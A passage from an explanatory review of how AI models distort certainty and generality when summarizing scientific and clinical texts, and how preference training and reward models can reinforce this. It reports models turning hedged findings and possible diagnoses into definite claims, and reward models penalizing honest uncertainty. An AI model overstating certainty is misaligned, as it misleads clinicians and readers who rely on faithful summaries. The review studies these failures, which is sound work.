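A model could broaden only the 80 abstracts that had no general claim. On the simple request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of these, ChatGPT-4o 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. None of the six newer models narrowed a general claim in more than five summaries.

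Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Their own counts make this hard to accept for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened the claims in 22 abstracts and narrowed them in two. If a model were equally likely to do either, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That holds for LLaMA and Claude, but among OpenAI's models the rate rose from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4o and then fell with ChatGPT-4.5. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures can't be used to estimate the rates for current models.

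#### Compared with summaries by doctors

For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts wrote for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The odds of such conclusions were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

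Odds are the share of texts with a feature divided by the share without it, so an odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean that broad claims were nearly five times as common. If a third of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, their odds would have been 0.5. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 2.4, which corresponds to 71% of summaries, about twice the experts' share.

The figure also averages over models with very different results. Against the same human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model, although Claude's summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts.

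#### Why did asking for accuracy backfire?

Across the models, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). DeepSeek changed most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. A prompt telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee guess that asking a model for accuracy may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one. Length could also explain the effect. If a model responds to the request by writing more, it has more sentences in which to make a general claim, and one such claim is enough for the summary to count. Their regressions did not adjust for length.

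### Is a general claim an error?

A reader might reasonably infer that coffee "does not increase" early heartbeats from a finding that it "did not increase" them. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that many of the shifts are ordinary inferences, because the study measured departures from the wording of abstracts, which are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Researchers routinely generalize further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting.

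This objection is stronger than Grawitch makes it, judging by the study's own data. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the shifts by type for the four older models. In every condition, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equals the number that moved from past to present tense. A general claim is in the present tense by definition, and so are most recommendations. The headline rate is therefore, in effect, the share of summaries that put a result in the present tense.

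Medical journals also favor the past tense, while other sciences often don't. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the full set of 200 shows that 88 of the 100 abstracts from science journals already contained a generalized conclusion. The older models' summaries of the science abstracts were generalized 83% to 91% of the time, about as often as the originals. That left little room for an increase, but it means nearly all the measured broadening by these models came from medical abstracts.

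*Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that 89% of 1,149 psychology articles described results with general claims. A model trained on such writing would be reproducing a common scientific habit when it changes "did" in a source to "does" in a summary.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general claims can be justified, and they did not judge which ones were. They argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get the claims its authors made, since the authors may have avoided broader claims because they lacked evidence.

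Some of their examples also involve much more than tense. In one trial, weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. A doctor might act differently without those details.

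#### How readers understand general claims

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a finding, including its tense, changes how readers judge it. The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each saw 18 research findings, six as general claims ("Statins reduce the risk…"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests". They rated from 1 to 5 how widely each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

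Across all participants and both models, past-tense findings scored an average of 0.36 points lower than general claims on how widely they applied. The paper's coefficients imply a gap of about three-quarters of a point for psychologists, half a point for biomedical researchers and a quarter of a point for laypeople. The two models rated past-tense findings and general claims almost the same. Compared with laypeople, the models rated general claims as applying more widely, while the psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as applying less widely.

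Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found that news readers rated headlines such as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking" and "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" as equally general. Only adding "some" before "teens" made the claim seem slightly narrower.

So a specialist who reads "reduces" instead of "reduced" may well draw a broader conclusion than the source supports. A layperson will draw much the same conclusion from either, so the present tense does less harm to lay readers than you would expect from the rates. Restoring the past tense would also help them little, because they need the summary to state the limit explicitly. Neither study tested what happens when a summary drops a dose, a time limit or a comparison.

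#### Do people prefer the hedged version?

Peters and colleagues also asked participants how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. Of the people who chose an option, 64% picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Another 16% picked the past tense, and only 6% picked the plain "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked the plain version 52% of the time, often because the wording was clear and confident.

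This is some of the most direct evidence that people mind a missing qualification when they see the alternatives side by side. Laypeople and experts gave similar answers. But the question was about how to report science properly, which encourages cautious answers, and a fifth of participants had no view.

But when participants rated findings individually, they scored hedged findings 0.14 points lower than general claims for credibility and 0.07 points lower for impact. The word "might" probably explains some of this difference, since it appeared in a third of the hedged findings and many participants called it vague. Still, a rater who scores summaries one at a time could mark down the careful corvadine summary for sounding less sure, but choose it over the unhedged one when shown both.

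### From "may" to "is"

Breadth and certainty are separate. "Corvadine may help patients" is broad but tentative, while "corvadine helped these 120 patients" is narrow and definite. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty alone. If *c* is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change for a source *x*ₒ and a model's version *x*ₘ is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

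Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which δ is not zero. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the certainty of the two versions rather than score each text separately. The model compared each pair twice, in opposite orders, without being told which version was the original. If the two comparisons gave different answers about which was more certain, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

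Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. These were rewriting tasks, with no instruction to shorten anything.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
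| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

In one case, a radiologist listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but Llama raised and lowered it equally often on science and lowered it more often on radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was also roughly balanced on science. When writing up scientific findings as news, the full-sized GPT-5.4 lowered their certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Larger models did not reliably distort less. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it turned into news.

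#### How much of this is disagreement?

To check the automatic judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 of the pairs. Agreement among them was only about 0.25. The judge's answers correlated more strongly with the average human answer than a typical individual's did (0.47 compared with 0.34), but that standard is easy to meet when individuals differ this much.

People asked only which of two sentences is more certain often disagree. Some of what looks like tolerance for lost hedges may therefore be disagreement about how certain the wording is. A rater who prefers "the data indicate" to "the data suggest" may think the two are equally certain, and others would agree.

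Disagreement can't easily explain the direction of the differences, though. If they came only from people reading the same text differently, increases and decreases should be about equally common. Low average agreement over all pairs also doesn't mean that people disagree about every kind of change. For example, few would dispute that deleting "though this may be due to chance" makes the corvadine summary more certain.

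#### From sentences to summaries

Hedges take up space, which gives a summarizer a reason to cut them that a paraphraser doesn't have. A summarizer can also omit an uncertain claim entirely, leaving nothing to compare with the source. Belem and colleagues began to study this by having models summarize, paraphrase and simplify 500 academic abstracts. For claims that appeared in both texts, distortion was lower, at 15% to 25%, but increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by at least three to one for every model and by eleven to one for Claude. These ratios are provisional because the researchers have not yet validated this version of the judge against people.

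### Does a lower temperature help?

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, or greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they advise anyone summarizing research for important purposes to use 0. Belem and colleagues, however, found that greedy decoding raised certainty distortion by 9% to 20% compared with ordinary sampling, mostly by making the text sound more certain.

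Both results could be right. If a model gives "causes" a probability of 60% and "may cause" 40%, sampling keeps the hedge 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. If the probabilities are reversed, greedy decoding always keeps it. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most probable wording more often, so it should help when that wording matches the source's and hurt when it is more confident.

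The studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures. Peters and Chin-Yee's result comes from 400 summaries at temperature 0 and is largely about tense, while the other study's result is about the certainty of single sentences. Neither result supports a general rule that lower temperatures make summaries more careful.

Specific instructions work a little better. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original's level of certainty. Together, these instructions cut distortion from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equally common, and about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

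### People inflate findings too

News writers preserved the certainty of scientific findings more often than the models did. Belem and colleagues used the same judge on news sentences that people had written about those findings, and it marked 23.9% as more or less certain than the original, compared with 44% to 75% for the models' news versions. The comparison isn't fair, because the writers may have had the full paper or an interview to draw on. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite suggests that the media inflate about 30% of scientific findings.

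University press offices also broaden claims. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a release about Peters and Chin-Yee's study, gives the share of "inaccurate conclusions" as up to 73%. In the paper, 73% is the share of one model's summaries that were broader than their source. The researchers did not assess whether the broader conclusions were inaccurate.

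How models compare with people therefore depends on which people are in the comparison, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out. The doctors who write for *NEJM Journal Watch* added few general claims, but a press officer promoting a university might add many. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect that models broaden claims partly because human raters reward confident answers during training, a possibility the next section examines.

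### Uncertain diagnoses in handoff summaries

In a clinical handover, "possible pneumonia" calls for more tests, while "pneumonia" calls for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models preserve this difference. They used a rule-based program to search 1,200 documents, including hospital notes and radiology and pathology reports, and found 9,184 pairs of a condition and a cue such as "possible", "likely", "rule out" or "no evidence of". The cues fall into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and not asserted either way.

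Three models then wrote handoff summaries, with and without an instruction to preserve hedges and add nothing. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

| What the measure counts | Plain request | Told to preserve hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that appear in the summary | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Of those, conditions with the same level of uncertainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
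| Of those, conditions now stated as definite | 38–42% | 24–29% |
| Of those, conditions moved part of the way towards certainty | 5–6% | 4–5% |
| Of those, conditions made less certain | 2% | 2% |

Multiplying the first two rows for each model gives the share of the original pairs that appeared intact in the summary. This share was under a quarter for all three models with a plain request and between 33% and 42% with the instruction.

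Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three models, was right 78% of the time when Du and colleagues showed it single excerpts and asked how certain the condition was. But it kept the right level of certainty in only 46% of the conditions it carried over into its summaries, so misunderstanding the cue can't be the main problem.

These rates probably overstate the harm, partly because a concise summary ought to leave some conditions out. About a third of the pairs are plain negations, such as "no pneumonia", which don't express uncertainty. The benchmark also has no level for a confirmed diagnosis. If a note says "possible pneumonia" on admission and confirms it two days later, the program records only the first mention, so a summary that correctly reports pneumonia counts as having turned a possibility into a fact. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the pairs and found that the program had extracted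 only 82% correctly.

The improvement with the second prompt suggests that many of the changes were avoidable. Rewriting the documents for patients, who are least able to check, gave worse results than summarizing them for clinicians. The three models kept the right level for only 34% to 39% of the remaining conditions when given a plain request.

Clinicians found the same kind of error when they reviewed summaries of phone calls about patients with heart attacks. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* reports that the model several times recorded a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had said only that it was being considered or was ready to give. A receiving team that believed the summary might not give the drug.

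### Omissions beside unsupported statements

Clinicians who check AI summaries tend to report more omissions than inventions. Four evaluations give both figures:

- Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes.
- Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had clinicians review summaries of 100 emergency visits.
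- Stanford University (2026) describes a pilot in which hospital doctors used AI-drafted summaries for their own patients and gave feedback on 100 of them. TechTarget reports the figures.
- Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analyzed written comments by ten physicians on 147 summaries of patient records.

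| Evaluation | Omissions | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Stanford University | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | 46 comments | 5 comments |

The figures vary so much partly because the evaluations use different units and categories. The Stanford doctors reported inaccuracies in 20% of summaries but counted them separately from inventions. Adding the two would bring the total close to the figure for omissions. The tool that Kahl and colleagues studied could take in only a few notes at a time, which caused some omissions that a newer model would avoid.

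These counts also don't show how many omissions involved a qualification. Kahl and colleagues give an example in which the summary omitted a whole fact, that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. In the one clinically serious invention they describe, the summary changed a patient's heart valve disease from severe to moderate.

Summaries by clinicians have gaps as well. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of 99 visits with those written by fellow clinicians. The physicians rated GPT-4o's summaries higher for completeness (3.69 vs. 3.25 out of 5) and accuracy (4.18 vs. 3.40). They preferred GPT-4o's summary in 50 cases and the clinician's in 38. But they checked both against the notes GPT-4o had received. The clinicians who wrote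 summaries had also met the patients, so the reviewers could have marked down true details because the notes didn't mention them.

#### Do clinicians mind the omissions?

Raters often notice an omission and accept it. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 doctors compared summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They rated the models' summaries less comprehensive (3.72 versus 4.13 out of 5) and found more errors in them (2.91 versus 1.82 per summary), but also rated them more concise and coherent. There was no significant difference between the two kinds of summary in overall quality or in which the doctors preferred.

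These raters scored the omissions, so they must have noticed them. They seem to have valued readability over completeness, perhaps with good reason, since an omission that harms nobody may not be a fault. The models' summaries averaged 0.84 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, which is low, though higher than the doctors' 0.36.

A simple verdict can leave out a rater's reservations. The physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study also marked each summary as positive or negative, and in written comments they criticized some of the summaries they had marked positive. Kahl and colleagues don't say how many of these criticisms were about omissions.

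A summary's total score can hide a loss of completeness if the summary is also more concise. In a Dutch hospital's evaluation, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries. The AI versions scored half a point lower than the doctors' for completeness and half a point higher for conciseness, so the median totals were identical. Yet both reviewers fully trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. Apparently they didn't think brevity made up for missing facts when deciding whether to rely on a summary.

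Clinicians can only judge the omissions they notice, and they may miss many more. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used an automatic detector to list possible omissions in 25 hospital summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked two doctors to check the top ten for each summary. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary as clinically meaningful. The doctors in the Stanford pilot, who had no such list, reported omissions in only a quarter of summaries.

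The two groups of doctors judged different summaries, and those in the pilot were busy treating patients. The doctors in Lin and colleagues' study also saw a short explanation, written by a language model, beside each candidate omission, which may have led them to think that some trivial details mattered. Even if half of the confirmed omissions were trivial, nearly three important ones per summary would remain.

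## What does a summarizer learn from these preferences?

A summarizer trained on raters' choices learns to write more of whatever they chose. If raters slightly favor summaries without hedges, because they don't notice or don't mind the omission, training can make the summarizer drop hedges far more often than that slight preference would suggest. In the best-known experiment, however, preference training made summaries more complete. There is little direct evidence about how it affects hedges.

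### From comparisons to a trained summarizer

Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model that had learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Their method then has three steps, which can be repeated:

1. Labelers compare pairs of summaries of the same post.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices, using the loss formula from the opening section, which turns the difference between two summaries' scores into a probability.
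3. The summarizer writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the summarizer to earn higher scores.

The full score in the last step includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln( π(*y*|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*|*x*) )

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the summarizer writes summary *y* for post *x*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the summarizer from settling on a single way of writing and from producing text so unlike the training examples that the reward model's scores are unreliable.

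In runs with an earlier reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the average of the logarithm above, a standard measure of drift, from 3.8 to 19.0.

### How 60% of the votes becomes 98% of the summaries

Suppose labelers compare the careful corvadine summary with the unhedged one. Those who miss the dropped hedge choose the unhedged summary 70% of the time, because it reads better. Those who notice choose it only 20% of the time. If one labeler in five notices, the unhedged summary wins 60% of comparisons:

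0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

The reward model's average loss on these choices is lowest when it predicts a 60% chance of a win. The unhedged summary's reward must then exceed the careful one's by

ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405

An ideally trained summarizer would give both summaries the same full score *R*. If one scored higher, writing it more often would raise the average. Setting the two scores equal and rearranging gives

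new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

where the odds are the probability of writing the unhedged summary divided by the probability of writing the careful one. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that started out equally likely to write either summary would end up writing the unhedged one 98% of the time. Even a model that had written the careful one nine times out of ten would end up writing the unhedged one 86% of the time.

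The outcome depends heavily on how many labelers notice:

| Labelers who notice | Wins for the unhedged summary | Reward gap | Effect on its odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.847 | multiplied by about 4,800 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.405 | multiplied by 58 |
| 30% | 55% | 0.201 | multiplied by 7.4 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | unchanged |
| 50% | 45% | −0.201 | divided by 7.4 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.386 | divided by about a million |

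Once more than 40% of labelers notice the missing hedge, the preference reverses and training makes the hedge more common. That threshold depends on how much the labelers who notice mind the omission. If they still chose the unhedged summary 40% of the time, two-thirds of all labelers would have to notice before the preference reversed. If they chose it half the time or more, the preference would never reverse.

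The example is idealized because actual training stops short of the optimum and a reward model can't learn a separate gap for every pair of summaries. It learns which kinds of wording tend to win across thousands of comparisons, so it might never single out hedges, especially if they are rare.

Still, the factor of 58 is plausible. It would be about 3,300 with the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs. Their larger final model had a drift of 14.0, so a typical summary it wrote was about a million times as probable as under the starting model.

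Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the summarizer on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so the same arithmetic applies.

### When labelers and researchers wanted different things

An earlier OpenAI project shows that a summarizer can learn labelers' preferences that the researchers don't share. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and called them "smart copiers". Stiennon and colleagues later reported that the labelers preferred copied text and often disagreed with the researchers, rating the trained model's summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor.

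In that case, the labelers preferred copying to smooth rewriting. A copied sentence normally keeps its hedge, so a summarizer that learns the labelers' preferences won't necessarily produce less careful summaries.

For the 2020 study, researchers trained their labelers, explained their own verdicts on practice comparisons, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. After preference training, the larger model's summaries overlapped slightly less with the posts, falling from 48.9% to 46.0% on a measure based on shared word pairs.

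High agreement between labelers and researchers is reassuring about the labelers' tastes, but both groups may have missed subtle losses. The *STORYSUMM* annotators agreed almost perfectly and still missed many errors.

### Preference training made summaries fuller

Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the smaller preference-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Labelers also scored the preference-trained models higher than the imitation-trained ones on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger preference-trained model's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the same model before preference training and 23% for the Reddit users.

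Two summaries of the post about a first date at the beach show what the extra coverage can look like. The imitation-trained model's summary says that the writer is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The preference-trained model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous and excited, but leaves out how recently they met. Both omit his remark that he had a girlfriend for three years, which qualifies "first ever date".

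The models had learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), but length accounted for only about a third of the larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained version. With length controlled, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 65% of the time. This adjustment may be too strict, since a longer summary can be better because of the facts it adds.

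All the models already scored highly on coherence, so training had little room to improve it. Coverage varied more and closely tracked the overall score. Preference training may be more likely to make summaries smoother but less complete when the summaries being compared differ more in how well they read.

The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because the same kind of labeler produced both the scores and the training data. Labelers who overlook an error when comparing two summaries could also overlook it when scoring accuracy. But the gain in accuracy could be an illusion only if the trained models made more of the errors that labelers miss, and the study does not show whether they do.

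#### Labelers punished large omissions

The news summaries are better evidence that these labelers noticed and minded missing content. On CNN/DailyMail, they gave an article's first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average and the reference summary 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, but would still have scored slightly higher (5.68) at the same length.

The result surprised the researchers, so they examined the 20 of 143 comparisons in which a labeler had rated the opening sentences at least three points above the reference summary. The reference summary omitted one of the article's key points in 13 of them and contained information not in the article in ten. Leaving out these 20 comparisons would have closed most of the gap, narrowing it by about 0.5 points.

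These faults were large and much easier to see than a missing "may". The researchers had also told labelers to give less weight to fluency for news, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points. So we can't tell from this comparison how much labelers would have let fluency make up for lost details.

### What the instructions rewarded

For Reddit posts, the instructions listed six qualities, generally with the more important ones first: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Clarity therefore ranked above accuracy. But essence, meaning how well the summary represented the post, ranked above both, so a labeler who followed the list would not simply pick the smoothest text.

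Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which should also have helped them spot misleading summaries. Many annotation projects skip this step, so their raters may notice fewer misleading summaries.

One of the study's examples shows how difficult the choice could still be. A woman planning her wedding worries that shopping for dresses without her mother will make her cry and that she will offend her future mother-in-law. One summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The other said only that she thought she would cry and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues considered the first inaccurate and the second accurate but too narrow. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

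The researchers picked this example to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so the vote is weak evidence about labelers in general. The "accurate" summary also overstates the writer's certainty. She wrote that she didn't know whether she would cry, but in the summary she thinks she will.

The other example was chosen at random and is more telling. A pet owner writes that the usual flea treatments have failed and that only the drug Comfortis has worked, though it may harm some dogs. The larger preference-trained model produced two summaries. One says that fleas are becoming resistant to most products, "including Comfortis", even though Comfortis is the one that worked. The other says that nothing has worked, omitting that Comfortis did.

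A labeler had to choose between the two summaries, and either choice would teach the reward model to favor a summary with a serious fault. A pairwise comparison can't record that both summaries lost the same thing. This single example can't show how often such pairs occurred, or whether the starting model would have done better.

### What the reward model could detect

Even if labelers notice a small loss, the reward model may not learn from it. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checking which version the reward model scored higher. The larger reward model favored the improved version 83.7% of the time, nearly as often as other people did (85.6%).

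In a second test, they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, and the reward model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time. It could usually tell who did what, so it might also catch errors like the one in the merged corvadine summary. But that error may be harder to detect, because the merged summary is plausible, while swapping roles often makes a story absurd. None of the artificial tests removed or weakened a hedge.

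The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. It favored improvements that lengthened the summary about as often as people did (89.2% and 88.6%), but it favored improvements that shortened the summary only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. This bias could protect hedges, since the careful corvadine summary is seven words longer than the unhedged one. Under a strict length limit, however, a summarizer could use those seven words for something labelers value more.

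Reward models can also learn to reward false additions. The researchers took summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the original higher only 34.3% of the time, probably because many of its training posts asked for advice. The larger one scored the original higher 74.5% of the time.

Errors in the reward model matter more when a summarizer is strongly optimized against it. As Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarizers more strongly against an earlier reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better, then liked them less, until higher rewards went with worse summaries in people's judgment. A fault in a preference-trained model's summary may therefore reflect something raters favored, or only an error in the reward model.

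### Raters choose hedged text slightly less often

Preference data contain a small bias against hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four sets of comparisons for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". These appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. One of the four sets was the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' study, but the paper gives only combined figures, and the other sets contain mostly chatbot answers.

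By these figures, people chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge. Training could amplify even this slight bias. If every hedged text had been compared with an unhedged one, and the reward model attributed the whole difference to the hedge, then by the formula above with β = 0.1, training would roughly triple the odds of unhedged wording over hedged wording.

Hedging may not be the only reason raters rejected hedged answers. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so those answers may have been worse in other ways. Phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). Raters favored plain statements, and a summarizer produces one when it deletes a hedge.

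Readers tend to take plain statements as confident ones. In another part of the study, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to trivia questions and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on 86% of answers with plain openings, 89% of those with openly confident openings and 10% of those with hedged openings. So a reader of the unhedged corvadine summary may well assume the benefit is established, though these participants were judging the AI's knowledge, not a summary of someone else's research.

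### Reward models penalize hedges more heavily

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model trained on these comparisons, using replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with confident openings 0.82 and replies with hedged openings −1.86. Much of the penalty for hedging may be a penalty for any preamble, since confident openings also scored far below plain replies. But hedged replies scored another 2.7 points lower. If the scores are read like the reward gap in the worked example, that is a far larger penalty than the raters' choices would justify.

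More recent reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one Zhou and colleagues used (DeBERTa in the table), on questions from four benchmarks. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and compared it with a wrong answer stated plainly. Accuracy, meaning how often the correct answer scored higher, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

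They also tested how the models responded to length by comparing a wrong answer to a school math problem with either a concise or a wordy correct answer.

| Reward model | Points lost when the correct answer was hedged | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
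| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Hedging lowered DeBERTa's accuracy the least, but that accuracy was already low and had less room to fall. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a widely used ranking of reward models, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time on math questions.

The penalty for hedging depended little on whether the doubt was justified. On a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

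The results for length suggest that a hedge no longer benefits from a bias toward longer text. DeBERTa strongly favored wordy answers, but the four newer models scored them lower, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the old bias. However, the wordy answers were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, so a seven-word hedge might have little effect on the score.

#### Removing the penalty

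Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers before it assigns a score. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted that component from each new text:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

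Here **h** is the list of numbers for the text and **p** is the hedging direction, scaled to length 1. Afterwards, hedging lowered no model's score by more than 1.8 points, and DeBERTa did slightly better with hedged answers. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Reward models can evidently recognize good answers without a blanket penalty for hedges.

#### Would summaries suffer the same penalty?

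The hedges in these experiments expressed the answerer's own doubt, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Paris," which is a poor answer for someone who wants to know the capital of France. A hedge in a summary can instead report something the researchers found, such as "This may be due to chance," and a reward model with access to the source could recognize it as part of the content.

People seem to make this distinction, at least when asked. Most participants in Peters and colleagues' study thought "This study suggests" was the best way to report a finding. Neither reward-model study tested whether the models make the same distinction. Fein and colleagues also didn't examine whether a language model trained with these rewards would hedge less.

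### Newer models are not a before-and-after test

Peters and Chin-Yee found that many newer models broadened scientific claims more often than older ones, and suspected that training on human ratings was partly responsible. Their comparison can't show this, because older models such as Llama 2 also had preference training. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, training text and typical summary length. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of broadened claims rose and then fell, although the company presumably used preference training throughout.

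Comparing the same model before and after preference training would give better evidence. Three studies make roughly this comparison, but none counts the source qualifications that the summaries omit.

#### Hedging in answers

Zhou and colleagues compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models: one with no further training, one that had learned from examples and one also trained on human preferences. When answering multiple-choice questions, the first two used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the third did the reverse. Llama 2 models also shifted toward certainty after further training, though that training included examples as well as preferences.

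This fits the idea that preference training discourages hedges. But most of the prompts asked the models to express their confidence, which few people do when they want a summary. The three OpenAI models may also have differed in ways the company did not disclose.

#### Faithfulness of Reddit summaries

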